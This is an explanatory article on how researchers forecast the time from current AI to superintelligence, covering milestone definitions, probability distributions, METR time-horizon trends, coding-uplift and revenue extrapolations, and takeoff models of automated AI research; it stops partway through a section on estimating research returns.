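# How researchers forecast the time from today's AI to superintelligence

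## What is being forecast, and what does a timeline distribution say?

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach given levels of ability. Most of the current argument is about how long it will take to get from today's AI to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Today's systems already do much of the coding and some of the research behind new AI. In November 2026, forecasts differed widely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI would overtake the best human AI researchers during 2027. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz noted in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that many others were sceptical of dates so close.

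Some of that spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but some exists only because people forecast different events and quote different points on their probability distributions.

### The milestones

Lifland and Halstead work at the AI Futures Project, a research organisation. Mowshowitz and others now use its milestones, which range from narrow to broad.

An Automated Coder (AC) is AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI that writes nearly all of a company's code can still fall short of this if the engineers who direct and fix its work are worth more to the company than the AI is. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of how AI comes to automate its own development, defines an AC more exactly as AI that, working alone on 5% of the company's computing power, codes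 as fast as the company's human coders would without AI.

A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Besides coding skill, it needs research taste, which is skill at choosing what to try, designing experiments and interpreting their results. In the model, the AI has enough taste if it contributes as much taste as the company's human researchers would if they were all as good as the best of them.

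AC and SAR both concern AI development. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading people in almost every kind of mental work, including accounting and law. With the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence (ASI) as AI that exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional, measured in standard deviations. If the best person in a field is four standard deviations above the median, an ASI is twelve above it. Nobody has ever seen a performer that far above the median, so the definition works better as a point in a model than as a practical test. The project calls its translation from research ability into general ability very rough. The period from the automation of AI research to ASI is called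 takeoff.

Two forecasters can seem to disagree because they use "superintelligence" to mean different things. Mowshowitz writes of a superintelligence that can fully automate AI research, or even do all digital tasks. The AI Futures Project would call that a SAR or a TED-AI, not yet an ASI. So his odds of "superintelligence in 2027" and someone else's odds of ASI in 2027 are for different events.

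The term "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, causes even more confusion. Around the start of 2026, the writer Dean Ball held that Claude Opus 4.5, then a new model, was basically AGI. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, disagreed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, partly because the model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit. She proposed a milestone that would be harder to weaken, a self-sufficient AI population that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Those AIs would have to mine quartz, make chips and keep power stations running, using robots for the physical work. In January 2026, Cotra thought this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Someone who expects a SAR in 2027 and someone who expects self-sufficient AI in 2036 may have the same future in mind, one in which it takes nine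 years after the SAR to build the necessary robots and factories.

The wording of a question alone can change a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median forecast was 2047 for unaided machines that outperform humans in every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. Machines that met the first description could presumably do every job, so it is hard to explain why the second date is 69 years later.

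### Reading a distribution

A timeline distribution is the set of probabilities a forecaster assigns to the possible arrival dates of a milestone. For example, a forecaster at the end of 2026 might hold the following view of when superintelligence will arrive (the numbers are invented).

| By the end of | Cumulative probability | Average per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 15% |
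| 2028 | 26% | 11% |
| 2031 | 50% | 8% |
| 2035 | 67% | about 4% |
| 2040 | 78% | about 2% |
| 2050 | 87% | about 1% |
| 2060 | 90% | 0.3% |

The cumulative probability is the chance that the milestone has arrived by a given date, so it never falls as the date gets later. The median is the date at which it reaches 50%, which here is the end of 2031, five years from now. The same forecaster also gives a 15% chance that the milestone arrives within the next twelve months. Someone who hears only the median and plans on having five years misses this chance of early arrival, which is the part of the forecast that matters most for planning.

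The 10th percentile is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 10%, here around August 2027, and the 90th percentile is the end of 2060. The near end of a distribution is the earliest dates with a serious probability. The long tail is the probability given to dates many years or decades away, including, here, the last 10% for "after 2060 or never". This forecaster can't use an average date because "never" has no date.

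The most likely year in the table is 2027, although the forecaster gives an 85% chance that 2027 will pass without superintelligence. People often confuse the most likely year with the median. The best-known case involves *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose writer worked on the scenario, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had later medians. The same post suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one, meaning about four in five futures would go more slowly. When the project published a model with later dates in December 2025, one reader thought the forecast had slipped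 four years, from 2027 to 2031. The AI Futures Project replied that its authors' medians had been 2028 and the early 2030s all along.

A related error can arise when forecasters estimate a date by adding up stages. If each stage will most likely take six months but could take several years, adding up the six-month figures gives a date that is too early, because at least one stage is usually delayed.

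The distribution is lopsided partly because a milestone that has not happened yet cannot have a past date, while nothing limits how late it may come. Uncertainty about the speed of progress also contributes, because overestimating the speed by some factor shifts the date more than underestimating it by the same factor. If ten units of progress remain and the best guess is two units a year, the milestone is expected in five years. If progress is really twice as fast, the milestone comes two and a half years sooner than expected, and if it is half as fast, five years later.

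The AI Futures Project added, in its replies to readers, that growth in computing power and the human workforce is expected to slow over time, which spreads the slow cases over even more years. Evidence that the milestone is further off can therefore make a forecaster less sure of the date, because it shifts probability into those more spread-out years.

Real distributions can be more lopsided than the invented one. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for an Automated Coder were mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085. His median was five years after his 10th percentile, and his 90th percentile was more than fifty years after his median. He has since made his dates much earlier, but the general shape is typical.

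People may not have such curves in their heads. The 2023 survey used two forms of its question, one asking for the probability that a milestone would arrive by a given year and the other for the year by which it would arrive with a given probability. Both forms should produce the same curve, but the answers differed greatly. This is a problem for any survey of experts who have not thought much about the question beforehand, and the AI Futures Project suspects that most have not.

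### Forecasts with a condition attached

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, or, as Lifland and colleagues put it, with no substantial deliberate slowdown. Other people tend to leave out this condition when they repeat the dates. If governments regulate AI or the companies agree to a pause, the actual dates will be later, but that won't make the forecast wrong.

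The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of some milestone by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down, and a 30% chance of a pause that lasts beyond 2028. The overall probability of the milestone by then is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. Lifland and colleagues are calling for a pause, so they are forecasting something they hope to prevent. Older and newer forecasts are also hard to compare, because the project did not adopt the no-slowdown assumption until 2026 and its members had previously read the question in different ways.

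Other conditions concern how AI research works. Lifland and colleagues cite a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson that gives superintelligence in around a year, conditional on a software-only singularity, in which better software leads to better software ever faster without more chips. A reader who thinks there is a 40% chance that this is possible should put 40% of the probability on Davidson's answer and make a separate forecast for the other 60%.

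### Faster engineers and faster progress

Several of these forecasts start from an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up its own development, but the figures people cite measure different things. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. AI-attributable acceleration is the factor by which AI speeds up AI progress as a whole, and it is much smaller.

Suppose a team's typical experiment takes ten working days: four to write and fix the code, five to wait while it runs on the company's chips, and one to decide what the result means. Tools that make the engineers twice as fast at coding shorten the experiment to eight days, so the team works 1.25 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the experiment would still take six days, making the team about 1.7 times as fast. The team can do somewhat better by moving to research that needs more code and less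 waiting, but the chips would still limit its speed.

Faster experiments in turn drive only part of AI progress. Forecasters often measure progress by effective compute, which is training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If training compute triples every year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold a year. Doubling the pace, so that two years' growth happens in one, would require 81-fold growth in a year. If the supply of chips grows no faster than before, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold that year instead of threefold, which is equal to three years of algorithmic progress at the earlier rate.

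Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, follows this chain backwards from a doubling of overall progress. She estimates that algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast. She then assumes that researchers' labour and the compute for experiments matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of each. If the chips stay the same, labour must therefore speed up four to nine times, the square of two to three. Because the easy ideas are found first, sustaining the new pace takes more and more uplift, so she raises the required speedup to perhaps ten times today's speed. This would be as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside, which would achieve much more than hiring ten times as many people.

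Under the same assumptions, if all the researchers worked twice as fast, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast. If algorithms account for half the growth in effective compute, overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. Doubling only the speed of coding would have a smaller effect. These estimates depend heavily on the equal weighting, which Cotra chose for simplicity. If output scaled with labour to the power of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the range of four to nine would shrink to roughly three to five.

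Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI, such as a larger supply of chips, so forecasters specify "AI-attributable" acceleration. In its study of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Lifland and colleagues convert these estimates into an AI-attributable acceleration by a factor of 1.7. Outsiders have little means of checking this figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

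Any claim that progress has doubled in speed needs a scale for measuring progress. A single benchmark, or standard test, stops distinguishing the best models within one to three years, because they all score near the top. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The model's expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score one half.

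The ECI links easy benchmarks to hard ones through models that took more than one test. GPT-4, from March 2023, has an ECI of about 126. It scored 92% on a set of school arithmetic problems and 1% on a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier. GPT-5, from August 2025, has an ECI of 150. It scored 87% on the same qualifier but only 25% on the much harder FrontierMath. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, reports that capabilities estimated this way rose in a straight line over time, although the method uses no information about dates or compute. This helps forecasters because a change of pace then appears as a change of slope. METR's doubling is one such change, on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index.

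*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) compares the ECI with the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete, and points out that the ECI's units mean little outside the tests it combines because there are so many of them. We can use a score of 150 to estimate how a model should do on known benchmarks, but the scale doesn't show what score would correspond to the arrival of an Automated Coder.

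## How is a trend in AI ability turned into a date?

Most quantitative timelines use the same method. The forecaster picks a measure of AI ability that has been growing steadily, estimates its present value and growth rate, and decides what value would correspond to the milestone. If the measure keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time left is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still needed. That number is log₂(required value ÷ present value).

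To get a distribution of dates, the forecaster chooses a range of plausible values for each input. A computer draws one value from each range, works out the date, and repeats this thousands of times. If the milestone arrives by the end of 2028 in 40% of the runs, the forecast is a 40% chance by then.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a small forecast of this kind that she made by hand in January 2026. The best model METR had measured could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a human engineer five hours. That task length had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent growth looked as if it might be faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. The range mostly reflects uncertainty about the doubling time, since reaching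 40 hours would take three doublings in about a year, or one every four months, while reaching 15 would take only about one and a half.

The growth rate usually affects the forecast date more than the other inputs do. If six doublings remain, the milestone is two years away with a doubling time of four months, and three and a half years away with a doubling time of seven months. If the estimate of the present value is off by a factor of two, the date moves by only one doubling time.

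### METR's time horizon

Cotra used METR's time horizon, the measure forecasters have used most. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which covered twelve leading models from 2019 to 2025. METR measures how long each task takes people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It uses estimates where it has no reliable times. A model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures.

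In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the chance that a model completes a task as σ(β(log h − log t)), where t is the time the task takes a human and σ is the same S-shaped curve that the ECI uses. The fit estimates h and β for each model. Here h is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h the bracket is zero and the chance is one half. The parameter β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be far shorter than h. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about an hour.

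The horizon describes how difficult a task is, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work unattended. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon means an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, but the chance varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, so a two-hour task in METR's measurements is closer to two hours of work for a freelancer than for an employee who knows the code.

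The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, a main author of the original paper wrote that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter (METR, 2026).

### How fast the horizon has grown

The 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend. It reused the old estimates for models from before 2023.

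| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | about 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | about 7-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | about 17-fold |

Forecasters will therefore get very different dates from the same data depending on whether they extrapolate from the whole record or only the recent part. The choice of tasks also matters. The new suite steepened the recent trend by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%.

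Growth also sped up under the old suite. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the new figures, put recent growth at about tenfold a year and linked this pace to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The essay predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of all compute, the compute used for it could no longer grow so much faster than the total.

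The slowdown had not come by November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reported that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, again a tenfold increase per year, and had reached about a working week for GPT-6 Astra and other recent models.

Changing the starting point and the doubling time can move the forecast date by years. METR's original extrapolation had AI reaching a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, in 2030. If the horizon were 40 hours in November 2026 and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours in the middle of 2027.

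Some critics suspect that the method itself produces the steady doubling. *How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, almost any new model that solves one more task will continue the trend. This criticism has some merit, because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, so each additional success tends to multiply the horizon instead of adding a fixed number of minutes. But the formula doesn't make models solve additional tasks at a steady rate per year. If progress had stalled in 2025, the trend would have flattened.

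A related problem is that some doublings are easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* refitted the results of 26 AIs with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of two minutes and tasks of thirty minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could have inflated the trend while models were crossing the easy stretch. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached an hour by February 2025. But nine months later Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of more than five hours, so the easy stretch can't explain the recent pace.

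The growth rate also seems to change little when the human times are wrong. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in several ways, for example by counting failed human attempts, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, and an error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3. If every model's horizon is off by that factor, the slope stays the same, and at four months per doubling the date moves by about five months. The slope could still change if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

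### Running out of long tasks

The current value has become harder to measure as models have improved. METR's task suite in early 2026 had no task longer than 30 hours. It had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, and people had completed only five of those under timed conditions. METR estimated the lengths of the other 26, and it calculated that only about 80% of its estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length.

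Because there are so few long tasks, small choices can change the estimate a lot. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to about 7 if METR leaves out the public tasks, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of machine-learning problems among them. METR also tried altering the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon dropped to 9 hours, even though its record was now better. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope gently, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without them, the curve can fall steeply where the long tasks begin, so it crosses 50% at a shorter length.

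In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is well beyond the longest task in the suite, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If the horizon doubles every four months, it takes about eleven months to grow from the bottom of the interval to the top.

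METR returned to the problem in November with a capability update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The models did worse on work that needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. So the working-week horizon holds for easily checked tasks, but it may overstate what the same models can do in other parts of research.

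In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure that difference using figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's data and the ECI were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33, real work would lag the benchmark by about five doublings, or roughly a year and a half at the recent pace. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer. The comparison is imperfect because it sets an extrapolated benchmark score against a different measure of different work, but it is still a good reason not to take a date directly from METR's chart.

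### What horizon would be enough?

Until mid-2026, the AI Futures Project based its forecasts of an Automated Coder on the time horizon. It has named two weaknesses of this approach: nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and forecasters disagree about whether successive doublings will get faster.

Very long horizons are hard to define. None of METR's tasks at the start of 2026 involved going back and forth with a person, but most human projects that last months depend on colleagues. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year job alone, or that it can do the job with a manager's feedback along the way, as a human employee would. METR's author says there is no right answer, because the tasks don't distinguish between the two. It is also possible that no finite horizon would be enough.

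Forecasters therefore have to guess the threshold, and they sometimes revise their guesses. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Together with some smaller changes, these revisions moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

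The AI Futures Project argues for ever-faster doublings because it expects AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. Such an AI would succeed more than 50% of the time on tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. A quantity that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so the doublings must speed up at some point.

One version of the argument is based on how people finish projects that last for years. They make mistakes every day, but they notice and fix most of them. Suppose an AI makes one serious mistake for every hour of human work in a task and repairs 90% of them. It then leaves a mistake unrepaired about every ten hours, which gives it an even chance of finishing a seven-hour task with no unrepaired mistakes. If it repairs 99%, that horizon rises to about 70 hours, and at 99.9% it is about 700. If it repaired them all, the horizon would be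 unbounded, even though the AI would still make a mistake every hour. A related argument is that keeping a project on course for a year may take much the same skills as doing so for a month, so an AI that can manage a month may soon be able to manage a year.

This is a good argument that the trend will accelerate, but it doesn't show when. If the share of mistakes that slip through halves every four months, the horizon doubles every four months, without accelerating. An AI can also fail for reasons other than accumulated mistakes, such as not knowing how to do the crucial step.

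The data also don't show whether the doubling time will keep getting shorter. For models up to March 2025, METR found that a constant doubling time fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth has been faster since then, which could be the start of a continuing acceleration or a one-time increase in pace when reinforcement learning became widely used.

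An invented example shows how far the two weaknesses can move a date. Suppose the 50% horizon is 40 hours today and the next doubling will take four months. The table shows how many months it would take the horizon to reach various lengths, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Horizon needed | Each doubling 10% quicker than the last | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% slower than the last |
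|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 18 | 23 | 28 |
| 10 working years | 24 | 36 | 54 |
| 100 working years | 29 | 49 | 89 |

The disagreement about doublings changes the date by less than a year if the threshold is a one-year horizon, and by five years if it is a hundred-year horizon. In the left-hand column, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, even an infinite horizon is only 40 months away, since 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on adds up to 40. The AI Futures Project's model has an input for how much harder or easier each doubling gets. There was little data for setting this input, and METR's author noted in January 2026 that changing it alone could move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

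### Extrapolating coding uplift

In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead switched to coding uplift as their preferred measure, largely because they had a better idea of what value an Automated Coder would need. Their simplest version has three inputs: today's uplift, the doubling time and the uplift that matches the milestone. It assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. They subtract 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help. An increase from 1.25x to 1.5x therefore counts as one doubling, although it makes engineers only a fifth faster.

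Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20x. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, must grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.25 doublings, which at 5 months each is about 21 months. Counting from August 2026 puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in spring 2028.

Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of 5 months as a compromise between survey data and the views of other researchers he respects, who thought growth was slower. In two surveys seven months apart, Anthropic's employees put their uplift at 1.25x and then 4x. The gain over 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is a doubling about every two months. Part of that jump came from Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of the long-run trend, and correcting for this gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

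Other input values are easy to defend, because estimates of present uplift range from barely above 1x to the 4x in Anthropic's survey. The next table shows the number of months from August 2026 to an Automated Coder, with the required uplift fixed at 20x and the other two inputs varied.

| Uplift today | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
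| 4x | 9 | 13 | 19 |
| 2x | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| 1.2x | 23 | 33 | 46 |

The most favourable inputs bring the date forward by 12 months, to spring 2027. The least favourable delay it by 25 months, to the middle of 2030. If all nine cases are equally likely, the median is 21 months. The four earlier cases fall between 9 and 19 months and the four later ones between 23 and 46, so the distribution is skewed towards later dates, even though nobody added a long delay by hand.

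Part of the reason is that the formula multiplies two uncertain numbers, the number of doublings still needed and the time each one takes. A low present uplift means more doublings, and it delays the date more than a high one brings it forward. The gain, meaning the uplift minus one, is a fifth as large at 1.2x as at 2x, which adds more than two doublings. At 4x it is three times as large as at 2x, which removes only about one and a half.

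The spread across the nine cases may even be too narrow. People will tend to accept or reject the high uplift and the fast growth together, depending on whether they believe Anthropic's surveys, so the extreme corners of the table deserve more than equal weight.

Changing the required uplift moves the forecast date relatively little. The project's full model gives 32x in the median case, and Kokotajlo chose a lower figure because that model doesn't count the ways in which AI can complete a coding task less efficiently than a person. Using 32x would add only about three and a half months. By comparison, raising the required time horizon from one working year to ten added 13 months in the earlier example, even with steady doublings. However, uplift is much harder to measure than performance on a set of tasks.

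No date in the table is later than 2030, so a forecaster who gives serious weight to the 2040s must have other reasons, mainly that the gain may not keep growing exponentially. The supply of chips could grow more slowly, or the last few coding tasks could be much harder to automate than the rest. The full model allows for changes in compute and the workforce, and for AI speeding up its own development. Its uplift grows roughly exponentially for most of the period before the Automated Coder, then faster as that point gets close.

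In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues ran a similar extrapolation on self-reported uplift for research labour as a whole. It gave mid-2028 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone than an Automated Coder. They thought the assumption of steady exponential growth might be too conservative, partly because it leaves out any speed-up from automation. But they also thought employees might be overstating how much AI helps them.

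### Extrapolating revenue

Forecasters can extrapolate revenue instead of ability, because revenue is easier to measure and customers pay for what AI does in real work, including work that no benchmark covers. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project described the crudest version of this method, which extends the revenue of the leading AI companies until it is comparable in size to the world economy. Revenue was then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, a rate at which it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The project admitted there was something silly about this, since every fast-growing technology sector so far has eventually levelled off.

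In the August 2026 version, revenue depends on AI capability instead of the date. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead found that the leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. They extended that relationship and guessed how much revenue the leading company would have when it first got an Automated Coder. The ECI was rising by about 15 points a year, so the relationship implied about tenfold revenue growth each year, similar to what Anthropic had achieved for several years. If data centres grow more slowly in the model, or automated research speeds up progress, the ECI's growth rate changes and so does revenue's.

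The fit leaves out other things that drive revenue. A company can raise its sales without improving its models by using more of its chips to serve customers and fewer for research, or by changing its profit margin on each answer. It can also improve its models without raising sales, if it keeps the best one for its own researchers. Even with all of this held constant, there is no strong reason why revenue should rise exponentially with the ECI.

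The forecasters adjusted for some of this by hand. They expected growth to slow soon and used a median of 5- to 7-fold a year for the current rate. If an Automated Coder corresponds to ten times today's revenue, it is 12 months away at tenfold annual growth and about 17 months away at fivefold. If it corresponds to a hundred times today's revenue, those times double. Like the time horizon, revenue has no obvious value that marks the milestone, because a company could earn a lot from AI that still needs human engineers to direct it.

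## How quickly could automated research lead to superintelligence?

Extrapolating time horizons, coding uplift or revenue gives a date for the Automated Coder, or at best for a Superhuman AI Researcher. How long it then takes to reach superintelligence depends on a feedback loop in which better AI does more and better research, which in turn produces better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. People who model the loop today are less sure, because each improvement uses up an idea and the next one is usually harder to find, so the loop can speed up or slow down.

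One reason to expect a strong loop is the number of AI researchers a company could run. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. At that rate, ten trillion tokens a day would equal the work of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that AI as good as a human expert will cost no more to run than today's models.

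### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model uses the same equations for the whole period from today's AI to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project divides this period into three stages, based on what people still contribute.

In the first stage, AI automates coding. The forecast date for the Automated Coder depends on the expected growth of computing power and the human workforce, and on a trend, such as coding uplift, that helps set how capable an Automated Coder must be. The loop is already running in this stage, because AI that writes code gets experiments started sooner.

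In the second stage, AI automates research taste. Better taste means more progress from each experiment. In August 2026, Lifland's median estimate was that the best human researcher has about four times the taste of the median researcher. The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste already is when the Automated Coder arrives, and how quickly its taste improves. The output is a forecast date for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

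In the third stage, the intelligence explosion, people no longer contribute to AI research. The model's inputs are therefore the company's chips and the AI's research ability, and its outputs are dates for TED-AI and ASI. Faster coding hardly helps at this stage because experiments spend most of their time waiting for chips, but better research taste can still get more out of each experiment. If taste improves quickly enough, each doubling of AI ability takes less time than the last, even without more chips or faster coding, which the project calls a taste-only singularity. If ideas become harder to find faster than taste improves, progress slows and reaching ASI requires more chips. Some runs of the model go from a Superhuman AI Researcher to ASI in months, while others slow down in this way.

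Davidson, who works at Forethought, built an earlier takeoff model in 2023. He divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much additional effective compute AI would need to go from automating 20% of them to all of them. His later work concentrates on software and how far research can still improve its efficiency.

### When does the loop speed up?

Economists use a simple equation for technological progress that also describes this loop. Let S be the level of AI software, which doubles when the same chips can do twice as much. Then:

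growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

R is research effort and c is a constant that sets the initial speed. The exponent λ captures the limits of working in parallel. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.7 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.6 and research effort stays the same, each doubling of S slows progress by about a third.

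Now suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed number of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

The table shows three cases. In each, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues give as the recent pace of software progress.

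| λ | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 0.87 times as long | 26 months | 33 months |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | equally long | 45 months | 90 months |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.15 times as long | 91 months | 38 years |

Small differences in λ and β hardly matter for the first two or three doublings, but they eventually make the difference between a takeoff of under three years and one of several decades. In the top row, the total never passes 35 months, however many doublings we add. Modellers call this a singularity. They don't expect software to become infinitely good, so the equation must stop working at some point.

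These times also depend on the starting pace. The 4.5-month doubling time describes research done mostly by people. If replacing them with AI immediately made progress five times as fast, every time in the table would be a fifth as long. Even in the bottom row, a thousandfold improvement would then take only 18 months. A forecaster can therefore expect a fast takeoff without believing that r is above 1.

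Progress continues even when r is below 1, as long as the supply of chips keeps growing. If the number of AI researchers is proportional to the software level times the number of chips, software eventually grows r/(1−r) times as fast as the chip supply. With r at 0.75, that is three times as fast. If chips doubled every two years, software would then double every eight months, which is slower than today.

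### Estimates of r

Researchers can use past growth to estimate r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. If research effort and software both grew at steady rates, the extra effort must have exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

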